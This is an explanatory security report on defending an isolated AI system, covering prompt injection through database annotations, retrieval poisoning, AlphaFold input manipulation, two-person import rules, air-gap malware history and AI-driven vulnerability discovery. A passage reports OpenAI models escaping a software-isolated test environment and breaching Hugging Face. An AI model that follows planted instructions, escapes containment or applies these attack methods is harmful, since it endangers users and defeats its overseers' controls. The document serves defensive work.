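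SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that an AI agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The example system has to read the update and handle confidential questions, so it should not be able to send messages, run programs or alter files. This restriction has little effect on biologists who only want answers. For systems that must act, Google DeepMind's CaMeL has the model propose each action and an ordinary program allow or block it, but SC Media says nobody has yet built a production-ready version.

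Ordinary code can also check the model's answers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an attacking program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter protected known secrets, which a program can search for, and no program can search an answer for a false claim about a protein in the same way. But the site can copy a protein's hazard code directly from the database and display it beside the answer, so that the model cannot misreport it.

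The model should also have no way to write to the database or carry notes from one user's session to the next. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that poisoned content in a model's documents or memory can persist across sessions. If the model could save what it read, the attacker's text might remain after staff deleted the original record.

### Cross-checking and tracing

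Korn's results support using systems that compare many passages, but comparison helps only if the sources are independent. The public archives copy from one another, so three matching records may all come from one submission. The false bacterial proteins would have passed a check that only counted matches.

A better check compares the annotation with the sequence. If a sequence closely resembles known toxins but is annotated as harmless, staff should hold the record. An attacker could evade the check by changing the sequence, but the record would then describe a different protein from the one biologists look up. The check can fail because similar proteins sometimes have different functions and some proteins have no known relatives. Staff can also compare each release with the previous one and review every record whose hazard code has changed.

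When someone doubts an answer, staff can check the system's log to see which records the model received. To find the one responsible, they can ask the question again with each record removed in turn. This takes 20 extra runs for 20 records. It can fail if several false records agree, because removing one leaves the others in place. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) instead proposes measuring how individual tokens influence the answer. Tracing can't prevent the first wrong answer, and nobody will start it if the answer looks plausible. Once staff have found one planted record, they can search for others from the same submitter, provided the supplier has kept a list linking record numbers to submitters.

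### Models that read only sequences

A protein-structure model such as AlphaFold 3 wasn't trained to follow written instructions, so an English sentence in an annotation can't redirect it, and the site need not give it the annotations at all. If a language model also sees the sequences, there is still a small risk, because a valid protein sequence can spell English words. Every letter in REPLYSAFE, for example, stands for an amino acid. A language model probably wouldn't act on such a sequence, but the site can remove the risk by showing that model only the record number.

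False sequences can still mislead a structure model, because its prediction depends partly on which related sequences the search finds. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (2023), Wayment-Steele and colleagues divided the known relatives of certain proteins into groups and gave AlphaFold 2 one group at a time. For proteins that naturally switch between two shapes, different groups could produce different shapes. They used real sequences and were not testing an attack, but someone who submitted enough false relatives might influence a prediction similarly. This would be difficult for a well-studied protein with thousands of relatives and easier for an obscure one with a handful.

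The example site could therefore run two models. The structure model would search all one billion sequences, while the language model would read only the reviewed prose, the coded fields and the structure model's results. Neither model would then receive unreviewed annotations.

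## Two-person rules and handling procedures

Even an excellent checker can't protect a site from an employee who carries a disk past it. One person with the right keys could skip the trial load, swap disks after the inspection, or load a release that failed. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to complete an action. The rule does little good unless the site also decides who does each job and who holds the disk at all times.

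Most published transfer rules were written to prevent leaks. On 27 November 2010, US Cyber Command ordered staff to disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's secret-level network, according to the notice *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*. The next day, newspapers began publishing diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, had copied onto CDs. The order still shapes practice. The checklist item in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (June 2026) requires writing to be off by default, a senior official to approve each person who may transfer data off the network, and a security manager to keep the list of names.

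Australia's rules are also stricter for outgoing data than for incoming data. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), a trusted person or system must review, authorise and sign anything that leaves a secret system, while incoming data needs only the scan described earlier. For an isolated AI system, incoming data is as great a risk as outgoing data, so its owner should require the same review, authorisation and signature in both directions.

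### Who does what

For the example update, a site could divide the work as follows.

| Role | Work in one transfer | What this person can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Names the release, supplier, reason and expected size | Approve the import |
| Media custodian | Erases, issues and receives disks, keeps the register | Connect a disk that holds an update |
| Transfer officer | Takes a blank disk to the supplier and brings it back sealed | Enter the staging area alone |
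| Checker | Copies the disk and runs every check | Change the rules, or load the database |
| Two approvers | Examine the results separately and sign the release's hash | Edit the results |
| Loader | Starts the import | Load anything the approvers haven't signed |

At a small site, one person could serve as both requester and transfer officer, or as both custodian and loader. The checker should never also be an approver, because that person would be judging their own work.

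US defence contractors already formally appoint transfer officers. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), the officer signs to accept responsibility for the procedure, and a security manager certifies that the officer has been briefed and knows the rules. The form covers data leaving a classified system and authorises only five file types: plain text, web pages and three image formats.

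The custodian first picks a new drive at random from stock that the site bought itself, so that nobody can predict which one will be used. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide for industrial plants, advises organisations to buy and manage their own media and to distrust devices from anyone else. It also suggests labelling each device with who may use it, on which system and for what purpose. The custodian also erases the drive, because new media can arrive with malicious code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) require two complete overwrites for flash memory, followed by a read to confirm them. The three passes take about 3.3 hours for a 4-terabyte drive at 1 gigabyte per second, and they don't clean the drive's firmware.

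The custodian records the disk's serial number and gives the disk to the transfer officer. The supplier writes the update, puts the disk in a bag with a numbered seal, and sends the seal and serial numbers to the site by a separate route. On arrival, two people compare both numbers and photograph the seal before they cut it. The seal protects the disk hardware, since a signature already protects the data. It is weak protection that will reveal tampering by a curious courier but probably not by an intelligence service. Roger Johnston's team, at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, defeated more than 200 kinds of commercial seal, mostly within minutes and with simple tools.

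The disk should never go back out once the checker has copied it. Australia's guidelines strongly encourage write-once media for transfers between systems with different levels of trust. If a site uses a rewritable drive behind a write blocker, it must still erase the drive after each transfer, since the blocker can fail. A flash drive that has held secret data keeps its classification even after erasure. The simplest way to follow these rules is to use each drive only once, keep it locked away as evidence while the release is in use, and then destroy it.

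A one-way link removes the need to seal and transport a disk, which is one reason organisations want one. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes how US defence staff burned CDs by hand to move data between unclassified and classified systems until the agency approved a cross-domain system for the job. A site with a one-way link still needs a requester, a checker and two approvers, because the link carries whatever someone sends.

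### A log that no participant can edit

Under the Australian guidelines, a transfer log should record who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. NIST adds the device's serial number. For secret and top secret systems, staff must verify the whole log at least once a month.

Verification is worthless if the checker can later change "failed" to "passed" in the log. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. A person who controls the logging computer could still rewrite the entire chain. To guard against this, the two approvers can write the latest hash in a bound paper book at the end of each transfer and sign beside it. The staging machines can also send their entries through a small data diode to a logging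 computer that only an auditor with no other role in the transfer can open.

### When a check fails

The procedure should specify in advance how to treat each kind of failure, because the people on duty will be under pressure to finish. If a few blocks fail their hashes, the likely cause is a damaged disk, so the checker keeps the disk and asks the custodian for a fresh copy under a new transfer number. If the seal number is wrong or the signature is invalid, the transfer ends and an investigator takes over. In either case, the old database stays in service.

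Nobody in the table above should be able to override a failed check, because the requester wants the data and the checker may have spent a week on it. Repeating a check until it passes is also an override, so the log has to record every run and the approvers have to see the failed ones. If the site decides a rule is wrong (for instance, a length limit that rejects too many genuine proteins), it should change the rule through a separate request and start the checks again.

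Two-person approval is hardest to maintain for urgent updates, such as a list of newly discovered software flaws, which can't wait for an approver to return from holiday. NIST recommends weighing the danger of delay before requiring dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response. The site can keep approvers on call and shorten the checks for small lists in a fixed format, while still requiring two signatures. An attacker would first try to trigger any emergency route that needed only one.

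### Presence, approvals and split keys

People use "two-person rule" for three different arrangements, and each fails in its own way.

In the first kind of two-person rule, two people are in the room while the work is done. A colleague can see which disk goes into which socket and will notice if someone plugs in a second disk. But the colleague can't see what a typed command does inside the machine, and might look away.

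Another arrangement requires two people to give separate approvals, perhaps in different buildings on different days, before the software will act. This is better suited to judging a long set of test results, but it depends on the software that counts the approvals. If one administrator can edit the list of approvers, that person can add two fictitious approvers and bypass the rule.

Cryptography can remove that dependence by splitting a key among several holders. *How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into *n* shares so that any *m* of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. To share the secret 42 with *m* = 2, the dealer picks a random slope, say 15, and computes points on the line *y* = 42 + 15*x*. Three holders receive 57, 72 and 87, the values of *y* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The first two holders can subtract their shares to find the slope, 72 − 57 = 15, and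 then recover the secret, 57 − 15 = 42. A holder with only the 57 learns nothing, since a line through that point can cross *x* = 0 at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely. For a larger *m*, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *m* − 1, which takes *m* points to determine.

Shamir's method requires the holders to combine their shares on a computer, where malicious code can copy the rebuilt key. For approving updates, it is simpler to give each approver a separate key on a hardware token and set the live system to accept an update only if it has valid signatures from any two of the three approvers. No machine ever holds all the keys, and the signatures show who approved the update. Threshold signature schemes also avoid rebuilding the key, but they need more complicated software.

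The third key is a backup in case of sickness or accidents. The organisation that runs the internet's root name system needs three of seven officers to use its master signing key, and it postponed a signing ceremony in February 2020 because a safe would not open.

The approvers should sign the release's full hash, and the loader's software should check the data against it. If they approve only a name, such as "the September release", someone can switch the data between approval and loading. Comparing hashes by eye is also risky because people tend to look at only the first few characters. Eight hexadecimal characters amount to 32 bits, so an attacker with one graphics card could produce a matching false release within minutes.

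### Robberies that needed two people

A two-person rule stops a single employee who is dishonest or acting under threat. It also catches some mistakes, such as loading last year's disk. It doesn't stop two people who collude, or an attacker who can influence both.

Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, opens with two robberies in which both people sharing control of a vault were coerced. In 1983, robbers entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An insider had told the robbers which two. They poured fuel over both guards and left with about £26 million in gold and diamonds. In 2004, another gang took hostages from the households of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast who had vault keys. Both officials followed the gang's instructions the next day, and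 the gang got £26.5 million.

These cases suggest some cheap precautions. The site can keep the approvers' names private, draw the pair by lot shortly before each import, and have the two work in different cities. A fixed one-day delay between the second signature and the import would give a threatened approver time to raise the alarm, though an attacker who held someone's family for longer than a day would defeat it. The site can also give each approver a duress code that seems to work but freezes the release.

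Carelessness with the keys can undo the two-person rule without any violence. Pedersen also describes the Great Gold Robbery of 1855. The railway carried bullion in safes that needed two keys, and it kept the keys apart during the train journey. The thief got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice on the staff and made an impression of the other himself, from a key in an unlocked cupboard. Hardware tokens are much harder to copy than Victorian keys, but if an approver leaves a token and its PIN in a desk, anyone who finds them can use the token without copying it.

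Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), which governs the staff who handle the root signing key for the internet's domain name system, likewise warns that neglecting personnel security endangers multi-person control. Requiring a second person may add little protection if both people are badly vetted.

### What NIST and the SL5 draft require

NIST's control AC-3(2) requires organisations to enforce dual authorisation for the privileged commands or other actions they choose. In the accompanying discussion, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST repeats the requirement in SP 800-172 Revision 3, its enhanced rules for protecting sensitive information. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security controls, maps the requirement to a two-person rule for changes to sensitive systems.

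In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues add that organisations should focus two-person rules on operations involving protected models and their keys. At least one person with the highest of five levels of vetting must take part in any operation on the weights. They want split keys or approval software to enforce the rules, rather than a paper form. Importing a database doesn't involve the weights, so a site could follow this guidance and still let one person load an update. The site should therefore add database imports to its list of actions that need two people.

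The draft sets its rule about presence in a different control, PE-2(3). Only people with top-level vetting may enter a Red Zone (a hardened area that holds the SL5 network) without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The staging area may fall outside the Red Zone, so the site should explicitly extend the rule to it. Top-level vetting includes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, interviews with the candidate and referees, and rescreening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't vet people as a government can, and give this as a reason to require two people.

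NIST's AC-4(9) covers human review and lets organisations decide which data people must review and when. The SL5 draft specifies the data that detectors flag or can't process. Reviewers may examine all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work, with closer attention to riskier data.

Reviewing only a sample of the flagged records is safe only if the site discards the rest. Suppose the detectors flag 100,000 of the billion records, and reviewers find nothing wrong in a random 1,000. The other 99,000 could still include about 300 hostile ones. If the site discarded them all, the biologists would lose 0.01% of the database. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person about seven weeks, which is feasible for a yearly import if the flagged records matter. Neither choice would reveal hostile records that the detectors passed.

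### Approving evidence instead of records

At ten seconds a record, one person would need about 317 years of continuous reading to check a billion records, or nearly 1,400 years in working hours. *Trusted download*, an older US rule for data leaving classified systems, requires reviewers to check at least 20% of a large human-readable product. Checking 20% of the example update would still take 63 years of continuous reading.

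The approvers therefore have to judge evidence about the data. A useful summary fits on a few pages and lists the release number and hash, the number of records accepted and rejected at each stage, any mismatch between the two loaders, the test answers that changed and why, the detector versions, and every failed run. An approver can read it in an hour or two. Even if both approvers make no mistakes, they might still let in a crafted record that no check detected.

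This makes the source of the summary critical. If one staging computer produces it, malicious code on that computer can show both approvers the same false passes, and the second signature then adds little protection. Each approver needs some evidence that came by a different path, such as a hash that the approver recomputes on a separate machine. An AI assistant that has read the annotations shouldn't count as one of the two people, because an instruction planted in them could influence its decision.

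### How well second checks work

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of two-person approval for data transfers. The largest body of evidence on two-person checks comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a drug before the first one gives it.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks were better than one. Only three were of good quality. Of these, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Across the studies that reported how often nurses followed the rule, they did so for 52% to 97% of doses.

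*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), a later study, helps to explain the disappointing results. Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did a fully independent one for only 36 (1%). In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as a calculated dose. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double check than without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The odds were 29% lower when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, but those nurses may have been more careful or had a reason to be suspicious.

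A small randomised trial had more encouraging results. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) put 43 pairs of nurses through a simulated emergency with two planted errors. All the pairs told to double-check noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those using a single check. For a wrong weight-based dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the dosing error, and with so few pairs the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

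Approvers of an update mostly read the output of programs, so research on how people use automation is relevant to them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students with an automated aid that was usually right missed 41% of the events it failed to report, although their instruments showed them. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. A follow-up, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid missed and to follow the aid when it was wrong. Training about the problem made people less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, but no less likely to miss events it failed to report.

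The comparison between nurses and approvers is imperfect. A nurse works in a hurry, with interruptions, many times a shift, whereas an approver may have days and do the job four times a year, which favours the approver. But an approver can't see the thing being approved at all, while a nurse can hold the vial and read the label. The experiments also measured mistakes rather than crime and included no adversary, so the case for a second person as protection against a dishonest colleague rests instead on the fact that one signature won't open the system. A second signature should be trusted much less to catch errors in a report, and hardly at all if the second person has already heard the first one's opinion.

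### When approval becomes routine

The main objection to two-person rules is that people stop checking. After thirty clean imports, the second approver signs because the first one has. The complaint dates back at least to 1904, when a report to American bankers, quoted by Pedersen, found attendants "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". At that point the rule may be worse than none, if each approver checks less carefully because they assume the other is checking.

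It is probably best to give the two approvers different tools, so that a compromised machine deceives only one of them. One could verify the signature and recompute the hash on a computer that shares no software with the staging area. The other could compare the two loaders' exports and rerun a selection of test queries. Neither should see the other's verdict before signing, so that they can't simply copy each other. Dividing the work this way would mean that only one person checks each piece of evidence, so both should check the hash, which is the most important item.

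Rotation makes it harder for two people to collude or grow careless together, but it also leaves each person short of practice. With three approvers and one import a year, each would take part only twice in three years.

Planted errors are meant to stop approvers from signing off out of routine and to give them practice at spotting faults. An auditor occasionally submits false results containing an error, such as a hash with one altered digit or a missing block of records, and checks whether the approvers object. Laboratory work suggests why this should help. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses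 when targets became rare again. Airport X-ray machines insert false images of weapons into real luggage scans for the same reason.

Searching pictures is a different skill from reading a test report, so the size of the benefit may not transfer. The drills would still let the site measure how often approvers miss failures. If they catch 20 out of 20 planted failures, the site can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. The drills must resemble real submissions but be harmless if an approver signs one. The auditor can make them harmless by adding each drill's hash beforehand to the live system's list of files that the loader always refuses.

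## What a state-level attacker can still do

The procedure described above would probably have stopped most of the well-documented attacks on air-gapped networks. Those attacks usually relied on a USB drive that people carried between two networks without checking it properly. An attacker who has studied the procedure has to find another way in, and AI has made that search much easier.

### How attackers have crossed air gaps

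In 2008 somebody plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop with access to US Central Command, and a worm called agent.btz infected Defense Department systems. *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* describes the habits behind such infections. Pilots used the same drives on unclassified and classified computers. Staff abroad bought drives from local shops, in Kabul for example, and attackers began selling infected ones to local vendors. Stuxnet, which researchers found in 2010, exploited a flaw that let it run from an infected drive without anyone launching it, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

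The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross air gaps. Every one used USB drives, attacked Windows and was designed at least partly for spying. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows' autorun feature, which starts a program when someone connects a drive. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers couldn't send new commands. The list is probably incomplete, because isolated computers don't send security companies the reports they use to discover new malware.

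In 2024 ESET described attacks by the group GoldenJackal on a South Asian embassy in Belarus and a European government. At the embassy, a worm on an internet-connected computer probably copied itself, disguised as a folder, to USB drives. When a user clicked on the fake folder on an isolated computer, the malware installed itself and saved details of that computer to the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the attackers' server received those details and sent back programs to run on the isolated one. The malware changed one letter in the drive's boot record on each side so that it could recognise drives that travelled between the two networks.

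North Korean attackers still use this method. In a campaign discovered in December 2025, they used removable drives to pass commands and information between isolated machines (Park, 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*).

Flash drives used by Japan's army may have been infected before the army received them. 24 Kanal's *Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia, describes malware on more than 50 of about 480 army computers checked by investigators. Nearly half of the infected computers were on isolated systems. The drives were counterfeits that claimed to hold 1 terabyte but held at most 240 gigabytes. The army recorded no leak, and the cause may have been carelessness at the factory rather than sabotage.

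A network that its owner considered air-gapped still had a path to the internet. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* describes how Velvet Ant, a group linked to China, had access to the network for almost ten years. The group took over an internet-facing web server, then an internal server that could open connections into the isolated network. It could then run commands inside that network by sending an ordinary web request to the first server.

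| Breach | How the attackers got in | Import step that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| agent.btz | An infected drive in a laptop on a military network | Using only the site's own drives, once each |
| Stuxnet | A crafted shortcut file that Windows processed automatically | Reading the disk as raw blocks, without a file browser |
| GoldenJackal | A program disguised as a folder, on a drive that went back and forth | Accepting only signed data, and never sending a drive back |
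| APT37 | Removable drives that carried commands and data | The same two steps |
| Japanese army | Malware on counterfeit drives | Buying drives from known makers and testing them on a disposable machine |
| Velvet Ant | Servers with connections to both networks | Replacing those servers with carried disks or a data diode |

A test of the Japanese drives would have had to write different data to every block and read it all back. If every block held the same pattern, a counterfeit could return the right data from the wrong place.

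The table also assumes that only updates enter the site. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get Stuxnet into the Iranian plant. A maintenance technician's laptop or a replacement part can bypass every check on the database, so the site needs equally strict rules for them.

### An attacker who knows every step

Suppose a state knows the example site's grammar, the names and versions of its programs, and the date of the next import. A new flaw in the checker would be the most direct way in, but the checker enforces only four lines of grammar and has a machine-checked proof, so there is very little to attack. The index builder or the tokenizer is a better target, because the checker will pass a valid record even if it triggers a flaw in one of these programs. The record must also do nothing suspicious during the trial load,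 which is difficult but possible if the attack starts only under a condition unique to the live system.

To tamper with import equipment, an attacker needs access to it before the site installs it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting network hardware on its way to customers and adding implants. An attacker could add a hidden radio or a second light path to a diode in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues recommend physically inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. An attacker can't tamper with every network converter on sale, so a site could also buy ordinary parts from randomly chosen shops and build its own diode, as Story and den Besten did for $70. Two diodes in series, from different makers, would block a return signal along the fibre unless the attacker had altered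 both. They wouldn't stop a hidden radio, so the room still needs shielding.

If a drive with hostile firmware takes over the computer that copies its data, a different machine that checks the signature will still detect any change to the data.

The supplier is an easier target than the site because it has to be online to collect the data. A release altered there would still have a valid signature, as with the XZ Utils backdoor. The attacker could alter any of the billion records, including ones that no outside submitter could change. The grammar check would still block malformed records, but not well-formed false ones. The site could pay a second company to fetch the same public release, convert it by the same rules and compare hashes. This would reveal changes to the public data, but not to the supplier's own annotations, because there would be nothing to compare them with.

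A recruited employee can help an attacker without touching an update. The two-person rule stops one person from loading a database, but not from telling an outsider which detector the site uses, how long it holds releases and which index builder it runs. The attacker can then rehearse on an exact copy of that setup. The site should therefore choose protections that work even when the attacker knows them, such as a length limit. A detector is much weaker once attackers can practise on it.

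### AI has made flaws cheaper to find

Finding an unknown flaw and turning it into a working attack used to take scarce specialists weeks or months. AI now does much of this work, including on thoroughly tested software such as SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and browsers. In October 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in an unreleased version of SQLite. Google then fuzzed the same code for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. In 2025 the agent found a second flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which Google said attackers already knew about and might soon use.

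An attacker needs to run database commands to exploit either SQLite flaw. A supplier's ready-made database might make this possible, since an SQLite file can contain stored commands, but an update supplied as plain lines of text would not.

AI has also found flaws in programs that an import might run earlier. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a library that many signature checkers use, fixed twelve flaws, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. One was a buffer overflow in the code that reads a type of encrypted message, and an attacker could trigger it before the program had authenticated anything. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which reads video files. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

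These examples concern single flaws. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test of complete attacks. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a computer attached to the network, without login credentials. To succeed, they had to recover the password hash of the administrator account for the research department's Windows systems.

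Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Without human help, both models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. The fastest run cost about $50.

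Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no defender watched the network or responded. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. The router mistake is relevant to isolated systems too, because experts had designed the network and still left an opening. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment isolated by software settings and breached the AI company Hugging Face (also covered in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

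The models in Zero Energy could try something, see the result and try again, which an attacker who sends crafted data across an air gap can't do. But a state can buy the same programs as the example site, build a copy of its staging area and let AI agents attack the copy for months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 1% of the SL5 attacker's $1 billion budget would pay for about 60,000 such runs. Zero Energy provides strong evidence that this kind of rehearsal has become cheap. It provides much less evidence about a checker with four rules and no network services, since the models attacked complicated Windows systems.

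Other tests show rapid progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In April 2026, AISI had reported only that the best model could defeat small, weakly defended networks.

Poorer attackers may soon have this advantage too. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC expects models comparable to Astra will probably become available for anyone to download during 2027. Those who run a downloaded model can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer seeing what they do. The forecast assumes that open models stay 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and a narrower one since, but cautioned that the newer figures don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

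### The same tools in defence

Defenders can use these models first, and some already do. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, after finding 22 in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively". Two British government pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, ITPro reports.

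An isolated site can benefit more than most organisations from using AI models to find bugs, because it chooses every program that reads the update. It can have several models examine a few thousand lines of code, fix the bugs they find, and look for a proof that no memory errors remain. A company with thousands of different programs can't do this nearly as well.

The benefit of the defender's search depends on how many flaws the code contains. Suppose the defender and the attacker each have an independent 80% chance of finding any given flaw. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. With ten flaws, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 83%. Removing unneeded features before the search therefore helps a great deal. If both sides use the same model, the true figures are probably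 lower, because the attacker will tend to miss the same flaws as the defender.

If the site freezes its software in 2026, an attacker can examine a copy with the models of 2028. Staff should therefore use each new generation of models to search the same code for flaws on a separate machine, and replace any program that has a serious one. Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours suits internet-facing systems. An isolated site can instead stop importing until it has tested the fix, as long as no harmful record is already in the live database.

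### What several layers are worth

Suppose an import passes through three checks, and each stops 90% of attacks. If the checks fail independently, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw defeats all three. The share becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, which is 50 times as much. A fourth check of the same quality would barely change this figure. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 1% would cut it to about 1.1%. Money spent on making the existing checks different from one another is likely to achieve more than money spent on another similar check.

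The percentages are only illustrative, and a site has no good way to measure its own. They also describe an attack chosen at random, whereas a state will keep working until it has one that passes. Cost is a better measure for such an attacker. If three unrelated checks each take $2 million to defeat, the attack costs $6 million, but it may cost only $2 million if all three use the same decompression library. Unrelated checks also force the attacker to fit several exploits into one update, and each exploit must still work after the earlier programs have processed the data.

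Shared flaws can be in the processor, the compiler, the operating system or a borrowed library, or come from the people and tools behind the checks. If one AI model writes two checkers and then reviews both, the same mistake about the format may appear in both checkers and go unnoticed in the review. The example site could run its converter on an ordinary processor and its checker on an FPGA, and have different teams write them from the same four-line grammar. It could use a third kind of processor for one of the trial loads.

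Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to links between SL5 facilities, where traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. They also ask for diverse suppliers of critical parts, but only where feasible, because few companies make some of them. The draft doesn't require different designs for the programs that examine incoming data, although the argument is at least as strong there.

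Variety helps only if the data has to pass every check. If the site accepts updates either by disk or through a diode, an attacker can choose the weaker route. Each new supplier also adds people the attacker can bribe and computers the attacker can break into. Two well-examined suppliers in series may be safer than five that the site hardly knows.

### Limiting what an attacker can take

Some attacks may still succeed, so the site should also limit what malicious code can do once it is running. Even if an inward diode or a ban on outgoing disks stops data from leaving by the import route, the code can still send data out with the system's answers.

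Thiergart and colleagues would limit such leaks by capping outgoing bandwidth. They place the weights in a closed enclave and require hardware that restricts how fast any data can leave it, whatever the software does. The cap works because a model is normally far larger than the answers it gives. They give no figure in the draft and tell each organisation to base the limit on the size of its model.

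In the example system, 1,000 answers a day of 2,000 bytes each would average 185 bits per second. A cap of 1 kilobit per second would leave room for busy periods, although a single answer would take 16 seconds to send. The table shows how long malicious code would need to send three kinds of secret if it could use the whole cap. The model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, and a day's questions number 1,000, at 200 bytes each.

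| Cap | Model of 2 terabytes | One day's questions | Encryption key of 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 1.6 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 16 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 507 years | 27 minutes | A quarter of a second |

An attacker could shrink the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, but at the lowest cap the theft would still take 127 years. No practical cap would prevent the theft of a key or a list of questions. A stolen key can be worth as much as the model if the attacker already has an encrypted copy. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks, so someone who copied a disk in transit would need only the key to read it.

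The site can also keep the database on a different machine from the weights. The database machine returns at most 20 records for each search request. A small checker tests each record against the grammar again before the model reads it. If a crafted record takes over the loader or the index builder, the malicious code can access the database and the search requests but not the weights. To reach the weights, the attacker would need a second flaw, either in the checker or in the software that reads its output. The search requests still reveal what the users are studying. The separation also doesn't stop false annotations or planted instructions, which reach the model as ordinary text.

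If staff wipe the live machines regularly, an attack from a stored record has to work again after every wipe. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, daily wiping would have about a 97% chance of exposing the attack within a year. But an attack that evades the alarm once may evade it the same way every day, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

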